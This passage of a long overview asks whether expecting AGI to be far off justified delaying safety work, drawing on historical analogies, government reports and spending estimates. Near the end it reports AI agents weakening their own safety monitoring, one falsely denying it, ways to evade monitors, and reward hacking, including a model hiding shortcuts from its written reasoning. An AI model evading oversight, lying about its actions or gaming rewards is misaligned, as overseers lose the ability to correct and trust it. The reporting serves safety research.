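He also doubted that people who say "later" mean it. When MIRI was short of money, he noticed that people who planned to donate "next year" were often still planning to donate "next year" a year later. He advised anyone postponing safety work to spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best plan they could, and then to publish it.

### Less effort, or none

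Cotton-Barratt's assumption about returns gives a rough estimate of how much a later date for AGI should reduce effort. If total effort is *x*, one more researcher raises the chance of success by an amount proportional to 1/*x*. The benefit of hiring that person is then proportional to *q*/*x*, where *q* is the chance that AGI arrives in time for the work to matter. Hiring should stop when this benefit falls to what the same person could achieve elsewhere, so the right *x* is proportional to *q*. Suppose 100 researchers is the right number for someone whose median estimate for AGI is 100 years away. With a lead time of 30 years and everything else equal, the right number is about 36 for a median of 300 years and 11 for 1,000.

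A distant date justifies less effort, but rarely none. To justify none, a skeptic needs a further claim, such as a narrow range of dates for AGI, or Ng's belief in 2015 that nobody could work on the problem productively yet. It would have been hard to argue then that enough people were already working on the problem, because total effort was very small. Alexander remarked that Floyd Mayweather had just earned ten times as much from one boxing match as anyone had ever spent on AI risk.

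The expected date of AGI affects which work to do as well as how much. Ord's general preparations make more sense if AGI is far off, but the chance that it comes soon is a reason to do some technical research aimed at that case. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argues that funders should probably spend more now, but it starts from the risk that AGI is less than ten years away, so a skeptic who expects to wait 300 years need not accept its conclusion.

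Ord returned to the subject in March 2026 in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. His median for AI powerful enough to transform the world was 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. He thought the uncertainty was very unlikely to be resolved until events were already under way, when only the bluntest responses would be left. In July he told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. But *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of that conversation, lists treating "we don't know" as "permission to carry on as usual" among common mistakes.

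In *Broad Timelines*, Ord also recalls Helen Toner's observation that the meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have changed. Before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines expected AGI in 10 to 20 years and said that work should start immediately because preparation could take a long time. People with "long" timelines expected no sign of AGI within 30 years and called such work premature. Many defenders of long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years.

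## Historical cases of distant technologies and early precautions

Both sides of the AI debate draw on the history of other technologies. People who want early safety work cite experts who dismissed atomic energy and powered flight shortly before both arrived. Skeptics cite controlled fusion, which has been predicted to be a few decades away since the 1950s. People can easily pick comparisons to suit a conclusion, and Brooks acknowledges doing so in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*: "I started with the beliefs, and then found an analogy that works."

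### Atomic energy

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London, read about the speech in a newspaper. He was thinking about it as he crossed a street when he had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Russell and Dafoe cited the story in arguing against Etzioni, and put the time between the speech and Szilard's idea at less than 24 hours.

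It is uncertain how soon after the speech Szilard had his idea. Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb, in *Chapter 1 Moonshine*, dates it to the next morning. Jardine (2013), in *A Point of View*, notes that Szilard gave two versions of the story and finds early October more plausible. The technology took longer than the idea. The first reactor ran in December 1942, nine years after the speech, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945. The first nuclear power station to supply a grid opened in 1954.

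Historians also disagree about what Rutherford meant. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) quotes a fuller report from *The Times*, in which he was discussing firing protons at atoms with an accelerator. That method uses far more energy than it releases, so on this reading he was right. But a biographer quotes him as saying that people were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy on a commercial scale, which is harder to explain as a remark about protons. The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford suspected neutrons might release the energy, feared a terrible new weapon, and deliberately played down the prospect. This theory is hard to test because every public denial fits it. If Jenkin is right, the speech was not an honest forecast, and it shows that experts' public dismissals can differ from their private estimates.

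Doubt was reasonable given the evidence at the time. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that Szilard's idea needed a process nobody had observed, in which an atom absorbs one neutron and releases more than one. Szilard did not know which element would do this. He recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968) that he first suspected beryllium, because physicists were using the wrong mass for helium. He wanted £2,000 to have all 92 elements tested, and the chemist Chaim Weizmann tried and failed to raise it. On 21 December 1938 Szilard wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the chain reaction, because he could not make the reaction work. Chemists in Berlin had just found that neutrons split uranium, and Szilard cancelled his letter when he heard the news in January.

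In early 1939, Enrico Fermi, who later built the first reactor with Szilard, still called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", by which he meant 10%. Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* cites this as 90% confidence that a chain reaction was impossible. That is a little unfair to Fermi, since events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, and he was soon running experiments to find out. The physicist Isidor Rabi gave a better reply, that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". His point counts against the premise that precautions can wait, even if Fermi's estimate was sound.

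Forecasting became much easier once physicists knew the mechanism. In late 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, expected bomb production to start around the end of 1944 or start of 1945. He was about half a year too early, and the project cost $2 billion, five times his estimate of $400 million. Wellerstein thinks the accuracy of the date was partly a coincidence. But it fits Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between insight and grind, because by 1942 much more of the remaining work was grind, meaning it required sustained effort rather than new ideas.

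### Powered flight

On 9 October 1903, two days after Samuel Langley's flying machine crashed into the Potomac River, a *New York Times* editorial argued that mathematicians and mechanics might need "from one million to ten million years" to build one that worked. Its reasoning was that birds had needed thousands of years to evolve flight. EAA's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* notes that the Wright brothers flew 69 days after the editorial. Langley's machine had failed, as the editorial said, but that showed little about what another team could do.

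The astronomer Simon Newcomb made a more serious argument in *Is the Airship Coming?*, published in September 1901. Doubling a flying machine's dimensions, he reasoned, would multiply its weight by eight (2<sup>3</sup>) but its wing area by only four (2<sup>2</sup>), so each square metre of wing would have to carry twice as much. He concluded that the first successful flyer would carry "nothing heavier than an insect", and that carrying a man would require "some new metal or some new force".

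Newcomb's arithmetic is correct, but it applies only when the larger machine is a scaled-up copy of the smaller one. He considered thinner parts and thought they would be too weak. The Wrights solved that problem by bracing two cloth-covered wings with struts and wires, like a bridge. A wing also lifts more when it moves faster. Newcomb had shown that one kind of design would fail, and he treated this as a limit on all designs. Allen and Greaves made a similar mistake when they applied their complexity brake to engineers who were not copying the brain.

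Newcomb was less dogmatic than his reputation suggests. Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* found no source for the line most often held against him, that flight was "utterly impossible". In October 1903 he wrote that the twentieth century would quite likely reveal natural forces that would let people fly between continents. His authority still did some harm. According to *They Wouldn't Believe*, many Americans rejected reports of the Wrights' flights because eminent scientists had already explained why flight was impossible.

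Yudkowsky recounts that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. Wright was wrong by 48 years, but the mistake did little harm because he kept working on the problem.

### Fusion

World of Weird Things' *how do you build the everything machine?* (2025) applies to AGI the old joke that fusion power is always 20 years away, and Shermer made nearly the same joke about the singularity. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, did predict that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. In January 1958 British scientists announced that their ZETA machine had probably produced fusion, but withdrew the claim a few months later. American planners in 1976 gave dates between 1990 and 2005 for a demonstration power plant, depending on funding. They also described a level of funding at which the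 plant might never arrive, and later budgets fell below it.

In December 2022, a laser laboratory in California finally got more energy out of a fusion reaction than the laser light had put in, 3.15 megajoules compared with 2.05. But the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, and no fusion plant yet sells electricity.

Fusion power supports the skeptics' case by showing that well-qualified enthusiasts can be wrong for seventy years, even while measurable progress is rapid. Between the late 1960s and the late 1990s, fusion performance rose more than a thousandfold on the standard measure, which combines density, temperature and how long the plasma holds its heat. Rising benchmark scores could mislead people about AGI in the same way. But its history does not support the claim that AGI is centuries away, and part of fusion's delay came from a shortage of money, which AI companies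 do not face.

The comparison also depends on the kind of fusion. *AGI is at least as far away as nuclear fusion* concludes that AGI is no closer than commercial fusion, but concedes that AGI may be more like a nuclear bomb than a reactor, because it would sustain itself once achieved. Fermi suggested a fusion bomb to Edward Teller in 1941, and the United States tested one in 1952. More than seventy years later, engineers still cannot run a power station on fusion. If AI is like that, powerful systems could arrive long before anyone can control them well, which is what advocates of early safety work fear.

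### Szilard's attempts at secrecy

Szilard started taking precautions eleven years before the first bomb. He filed his patent in 1934, and in 1936 the Admiralty agreed to keep it secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. He expected people to call this premature until it was too late.

These early steps achieved little. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a case study by Katja Grace, says that Szilard's patent neither hid the idea nor interested the military, and that it is unclear which he intended. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, which was true of the versions he then had in mind, and they disliked secrecy on principle.

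The discovery of fission gave Szilard a second chance. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how he and his friends persuaded American and British physicists in early 1939 to hold back results on the neutrons that fission releases. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. They doubted everyone would keep to the agreement, and a news service had wrongly reported that Americans had already published the same finding. In April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. This estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

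Secrecy worked better in 1940. Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for slowing them down in a reactor. German physicists measured this wrongly, turned to heavy water instead, and never obtained enough. By that summer a committee of American physicists was screening papers on fission before journals printed them. But the lack of published papers helped convince Soviet scientists that the Americans had a secret project.

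MIRI's summary concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German programme, but that this may not have mattered much because the programme fell far behind for other reasons. Wellerstein also doubts the importance of the letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard arranged with Albert Einstein, and credits a British report in 1941 with doing far more to start the bomb project. Szilard's early worrying was probably most useful for preparing him. He had thought about chain reactions for five years, so he saw at once what fission implied. This modestly supports Ord's view that the best early work stays useful when the details turn out differently.

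### Mars, asteroids and codes

Governments have been taking precautions about life on Mars since the 1960s, although Ng's comparison suggests that there is nothing useful to do about it yet. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires countries to avoid "harmful contamination" of other worlds, and an international scientific committee, COSPAR, sets detailed limits. NASA baked its two Viking landers at about 112 °C for more than a day before launching them in 1975. The usual limit for a Mars lander that is not searching for life is now 300,000 bacterial spores. The aim is to stop microbes from Earth, which nobody could remove if they spread, from harming any Martian life or being mistaken for it.

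It is hard to say how much the rules have achieved. In 2013 the astrobiologists Alberto Fairén and Dirk Schulze-Makuch argued that the rules make missions more expensive for little benefit, because microbes from Earth have probably already reached Mars on meteorites and earlier spacecraft. The precaution was also less early than it looks, since a Soviet probe crashed on Mars only four years after the treaty. A single dirty spacecraft could contaminate Mars long before the planet had the cities needed for overpopulation. The treaty therefore shows that Ng had picked a Mars problem for which waiting was obviously right, but not that people should plan for remote problems in general.

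Asteroid surveys are a clearer success. In 1998 NASA set out to find, within ten years, 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide. It reached that goal a couple of years late, and none of the asteroids it found is on course to hit Earth in the next century. For much of that time the programme cost only about $4 million a year. Congress then asked for 90% of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but astronomers had found fewer than half by that year. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid called Dimorphos, in a mission that cost about $325 million, and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour.

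When this work on asteroids began, astronomers knew of none heading for Earth, unlike in Russell's thought experiment. Most of the benefit so far has been knowledge, including estimates of how many large asteroids exist and how many remain undiscovered. People working on AI risk have no similar way to count the remaining dangers.

Of the three cases, cryptography is the most similar to AI safety, because the danger comes from a machine that people are trying to build. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break the public-key codes that now protect most internet traffic. No such computer existed in 2016, when the US standards agency NIST invited researchers to submit replacements. NIST published the first three standards in August 2024.

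NIST started early because new encryption takes a long time to deploy. It noted in 2016 that the existing public-key systems had taken almost 20 years. An eavesdropper can also record encrypted messages now and read them once a suitable computer exists, so long-lived secrets need protection before then. Adopting the new standards is more expensive than designing them. In 2024 the White House estimated that moving most federal systems to them would cost about $7.1 billion by 2035.

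The years of testing also exposed flaws in the candidates. In 2022 two Belgian researchers used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, which had survived several rounds of review, in about an hour. If governments had waited for a quantum computer and then rushed to adopt SIKE, they would have replaced a code that only a quantum computer could break with one that a laptop could break.

Post-quantum cryptography is strong evidence against the claim that nobody can usefully prepare for a machine that does not exist. But cryptographers knew from Shor's algorithm exactly what the future machine would do and could design codes to resist it, whereas AI safety researchers in 2015 had no comparable knowledge of the systems they were preparing for.

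### The dismissals nobody retells

Stories like these cannot show how often confident dismissals fail, because people remember the failures much better than the successes. Newcomb's own article mentions a sound dismissal that hardly anyone now cites. Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by setting off dynamite, and enthusiasts ridiculed the scientists who correctly called the idea absurd.

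The distortion can be very large. Suppose experts dismiss 1,000 proposed technologies as remote or impossible, and 20 of them soon arrive. If writers retell all 20 failures but only five of the 980 correct dismissals, 80% of the stories will be about experts who were wrong, even though the experts were wrong only 2% of the time. A similar bias affects stories about late technologies, because people joke about those and not about the ones that arrived on schedule.

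Early precautions are also hard to count. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) looked for past efforts that resembled AI safety work, in which people acted at least 15 years ahead of an unfamiliar danger, with a narrow remedy, little feedback and little concern from leading scientists. All four examples it lists concern nuclear weapons, and one is a novel by H. G. Wells. It raises the question of whether such efforts are rare or usually fail, but four examples are too few to answer it.

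Newcomb was wrong about aircraft, but he correctly warned his readers in 1901 that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" is not a sound inference. Rutherford's speech is a good reason not to treat an eminent scientist's dismissal as proof, but anyone judging in 2015 how likely Ng was to be wrong still had to look at the evidence about AI.

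## How distance was used in policy and research funding

Between 2009 and 2017, four groups of experts and officials reported on the long-term dangers of AI. All four played down the dangers, but for different reasons, and only a White House committee gave a rough estimate of how far away human-level AI was. Over the same period, annual spending on safety research grew from almost nothing to a few million dollars.

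### The professional panels

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the AI association AAAI, set up a panel on the field's long-term future and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of altering genes.

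Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel was skeptical about a runaway "intelligence explosion" and about large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. Members wanted to tell the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turn attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges", but they gave no dates. The chairs called the pace of research "relatively graceful", and AI scientists themselves found it a little disappointing, whereas the biologists of 1975 had faced a sudden advance. But David McAllester, who led the panel's discussion of long-term control, thought computers might out-think people within a couple of decades.

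The same panel recommended more research on understanding and verifying how complex computer systems behave, to minimise unexpected outcomes. It also wanted work on defences against malicious software that used AI to learn about its victims. The chairs knew of no such attacks, but they favoured starting "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". The panel supported early preparation when its members could picture the danger clearly, and they could picture a clever computer virus much more easily than a machine that escaped human control.

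A few years later, in *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman summed up the mood of 2009 as "no high urgency for immediate action". Warnings had come from outside the field and seemed alarmist. Five years on, he thought a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear, but they still had no consensus on what to do.

The AAAI panel's study also led to Stanford University's AI100, a series of reports meant to continue for a century, according to Horvitz (2014) in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*. Five of the 17 people who wrote the first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), had been on the 2009 panel. Stone, Brooks and colleagues "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". They added that nobody had built machines with self-sustaining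 long-term goals, or was likely to in the near future.

Their report looked ahead only to 2030, so this finding has no bearing on whether a danger expected in 2050 needs work now. A few months later, scientists advising the Pentagon applied it more broadly, quoting it in response to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, although neither man had called the danger imminent in the remarks the scientists printed.

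### The White House report

In 2016 the White House asked for public comments on AI and received 161 responses. MIRI published excerpts from the responses that discussed safety and long-term outcomes. Sven Koenig, writing for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM SIGAI), said that superhuman AI was "decades away and might never be realized". He feared that exaggerated beliefs about AI would lead to disappointment, a backlash and less innovation. Stephen Smith, writing for AAAI, said that most AI researchers were skeptical about superintelligence and that "false perceptions of threat" should not hold research back. But he also called research on making AI safer "urgently needed" and wanted the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering.

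Both men were mainly defending AI research against restrictions, which even MIRI did not want. Its director, Nate Soares, advised against "broad regulatory interventions" and asked for technical research on control instead. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI suggested public funding for work on making AI share its users' values, so that researchers could start early "rather than trying to react to serious problems after they occur".

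That October, the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, published the government's conclusions in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that General AI "will not be achieved for at least decades". It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It said the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to tackle existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and to fund some research on what AI might be able to do in the longer term and how to handle the resulting difficulties. The council allowed that "prudence dictates some attention"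 to harmful superintelligence, but did not want this concern to be the main driver of policy.

The council was more confident about the date than its own sources justified. In its cover letter, it called human-level AI "very unlikely" within 20 years, or by 2036. But it noted in a footnote that expert estimates ranged from 2030 to centuries away, and it cited Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which the median respondent gave even odds by 2040. In another footnote, it reported that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead had rarely done better than a coin toss.

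The council's argument that the policies would be the same is stronger because it can hold at any date. Rules for very powerful AI would have had little to regulate in 2016. In 2023, for example, President Biden ordered companies to report any training run that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and no training run in 2016 had used even a hundredth of that. MIRI, which took the fears very seriously, called the council's recommendations on AGI "reasonable".

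The argument is weakest on research funding. If the fears were justified, the government had reason to fund much more work on controlling advanced AI, and to start early, since training researchers takes years. The council supported such research in principle, but none of its 23 recommendations set aside money for it. It recommended more basic and long-term AI research of all kinds and, separately, that AI and safety professionals keep building a "mature field of AI safety engineering". A companion document, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), included long-term safety among its research aims, also without a budget. In 2023 the National Science Foundation awarded $10.9 million for research on safe machine-learning systems, partly funded by Open Philanthropy.

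Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, thought the council's low estimate of AI's importance had also weakened its advice on openness. Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and means of all advanced AI systems, while the council had recommended openness only in narrower cases, such as systems that state and local governments buy with federal grants. Someone who accepted the fears might have wanted this broader right in 2016 and someone who rejected them might not, so it is a small counterexample to the council's argument.

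President Obama said in an interview with *Wired* that he thought general AI was still a long way off, and that he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. If it came in three or five decades, he said, later generations were "going to be able to see it coming and figure it out".

Obama predicted that people would notice AGI approaching and that they would then have enough time to deal with it. Yudkowsky's fire-alarm essay later challenged the first prediction, and Obama gave no reason for the second. The council recommended watching for milestones but warned that competition might make companies more secretive and progress harder to follow. That has happened to some extent. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's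 models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### The advice to the Pentagon

JASON, a group of independent scientists that advises the US government, was the most dismissive of the four. In *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), it wrote that most computer scientists thought claims of an existential threat from AI were "at best uninformed". JASON described AGI as a small area of AI research that attracted far more attention than its progress deserved. It saw a revolution in deep learning but "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI", and recommended that the Pentagon keep its AGI research "modest".

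This was a poor way to judge the distance to AGI. The most general systems of 2026 came out of deep learning, which JASON said was advancing fastest, not the small field that called itself AGI research. JASON had some evidence that the boundary was unreliable. It noted that people had long thought Go required something like general intelligence, and that deep learning systems had already beaten human players at it.

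JASON's advice on safety was much better. It warned that deep neural networks were weak on reliability, accountability and verification, and could fail in ways for which engineers had "very little human intuition". It advised the Pentagon to support an AI engineering discipline to address these weaknesses. A defence official who followed this advice would have funded work relevant to controlling advanced AI while believing advanced AI was not worth worrying about.

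It is unclear how much difference JASON made. In Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists says that JASON reports "do not set policy" but are "often influential". Eight years later, lawmakers were hearing very different advice. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced within a few years a model equivalent to a million top programmers.

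### Spending on safety and on capabilities

Estimates of AI safety spending are rough because people disagree about what counts and companies rarely publish separate figures. In 2017, Sebastian Farquhar, then at the Centre for Effective Altruism, added up organisations' budgets. He found that almost all the work in 2014 took place at MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which together spent $1.75 million on it. That would pay for about 12 to 18 people at $100,000 to $150,000 each. Spending then roughly doubled each year, to $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016.

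Toby Ord started from Farquhar's figure of $9 million for 2017, allowed for growth, and was confident only that total spending in 2020 was between $10 million and $50 million. The careers charity 80,000 Hours later put the 2020 total at about $50 million. In 2022 it estimated that 400 people were working directly on the problem, with a 90% range of 200 to 1,000.

Stephen McAleese, an independent researcher, went through the field organisation by organisation in 2025 and estimated that about 600 people were doing technical safety research and 500 were doing related work such as policy. If each cost $200,000 to $400,000 a year, including computing, the annual total would be $220 million to $440 million.

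| Year | Safety work worldwide | Basis of the estimate | Spending on AI in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Budgets of two institutes | US government: about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015 |
| 2020 | $10 million to $50 million | Growth from a 2017 estimate | Billions of dollars, according to 80,000 Hours |
| 2025 | About 1,100 people; perhaps $220 million to $440 million | Count of staff, converted at an assumed cost | OpenAI alone: about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, according to Epoch AI |

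These figures mainly cover work aimed at the most serious risks, and a much broader definition gives a larger total. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University used software to classify research papers and found that about 2% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety. Some of that research, such as work on making image classifiers harder to fool, would have happened even if nobody had worried about AGI.

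Safety spending has probably grown more than a hundredfold since 2014, but it is still small compared with spending on making AI more capable. On the figures above, OpenAI's research computing in 2024 cost at least eleven times as much as all safety work worldwide in 2025. Changing this would have been cheap in the early years. One per cent of the federal AI research budget for 2015 was $11 million, more than three times Farquhar's estimate of worldwide safety spending that year.

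### Whether the delay cost time

The state of safety methods in late 2026 is the best evidence that the field needed more time. In October, OpenAI described two cases where its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, the company had no satisfying explanation. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, METR reported that two outside researchers tested OpenAI's monitoring for three weeks and found several ways for an agent to avoid it. In December, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly".

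In November, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

None of this proves that earlier work would have helped. Before 2015, MIRI studied questions such as how an ideal reasoner should handle uncertainty about mathematics and when a machine could trust a smarter successor. This research mostly assumed that a designer could write down a machine's goals. Language models do not work that way, and their developers have made little use of the research. In 2024 MIRI shifted its main effort to policy and public communication because it thought technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

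One of the most widely used methods came from experiments on working systems. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that is hard to specify in code:

1. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip.
2. A neural network learned to predict their choices.
3. The robot practised movements that the network rated highly, while people went on comparing new clips.

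The robot learned from about 900 such choices. In 2022 OpenAI used the same approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to make language models follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Nobody could have run the 2022 experiment in 2010, because no language model was good enough then to be worth correcting.

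Recent progress has also depended on real models. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training directly on cases similar to the test also improved scores on it, but did not help on separate audits. Researchers would have struggled to predict this difference from theory.

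But the early field did supply researchers for later work. In 2013 Christiano worked with Yudkowsky on a problem in mathematical logic. That work has had little influence on how companies train models, but four years later Christiano led the backflip study. This fits Ord's view that it is worth recruiting and training researchers early, even if their first projects turn out to be of little use.

### A warning that carried over

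One early idea proved useful for later systems. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined an agent that could choose what it observed by placing a "delusion box" between itself and the world. They argued that an agent built to maximise reward would use the box to feed itself rewarding signals, a version of the wireheading that Scott Alexander wrote about in 2015.

By 2016 researchers had broadened the idea into "reward hacking", meaning any unintended shortcut to a high score. The Future of Humanity Institute cited Ring and Orseau when it told the White House that the problem was ready for researchers to work on. The National Science and Technology Council quoted an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, in which a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might cover the mess up or switch off its own vision.

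Real examples soon followed. Late in 2016, OpenAI described a program that played a boat-racing game by circling a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets. It scored 20% higher on average than human players without finishing the race. In Christiano and colleagues' work, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it only appeared to be holding the ball.

The problem is still unsolved, and attempts to suppress it can make it harder to see. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

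The early theorists identified a real failure years before anyone could study it in a capable system, but they did not find a way to fix it. Their work helped later researchers know what to look for. Another decade of this work might have produced a longer list of failures to test for, though some would probably have been irrelevant to language models.

### Other reasons for neglect

The belief that AGI was far away was only one reason for the lack of funding. In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, estimated at least a 10% chance that AI would transform the world within 20 years. Five months later, the White House called human-level AI "very unlikely" over the same period. Many people would call a 10% chance "very unlikely", so the two forecasts may have been quite similar. But Karnofsky made AI risk a priority and the government did not. They disagreed mainly about whether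 a small chance of early arrival was enough reason to act.

In AI Impacts' surveys, the date researchers gave for high-level machine intelligence barely moved between 2016 and 2022, while spending on AI safety grew several times over. A few donors evidently did not wait for most researchers to expect AGI sooner. But the donors' own expectations may have changed, as Ajeya Cotra's did at Open Philanthropy, and that could also explain the increase.

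Researchers had other reasons to stay away from the subject. It reminded people of science fiction, and its best-known advocates came from outside the field. A young academic could not easily publish on it or measure progress. After two AI winters, the field's leaders also worried that talk of danger would lead to restrictions or a loss of funding, as Koenig's submission shows. These problems would have discouraged work even if everyone had expected AGI by 2040.

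Commercial pressure can also leave safety research short of resources when people think AGI is close. In July 2023 OpenAI said superintelligence could arrive within the decade, set up a team to work on controlling it, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. *Fortune* later reported that the team never received that much. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, wrote as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

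The objection that AGI was far off probably did the most harm in governments and universities before about 2016, where it gave people a respectable reason not to start programmes that would have cost very little. It probably did less harm in companies, since several of the leading ones had founders who already took the danger seriously. Starting five years earlier could have given researchers more trained colleagues and a longer list of failures to look for when today's models arrived, although they would still have had to wait for those models to experiment on them.
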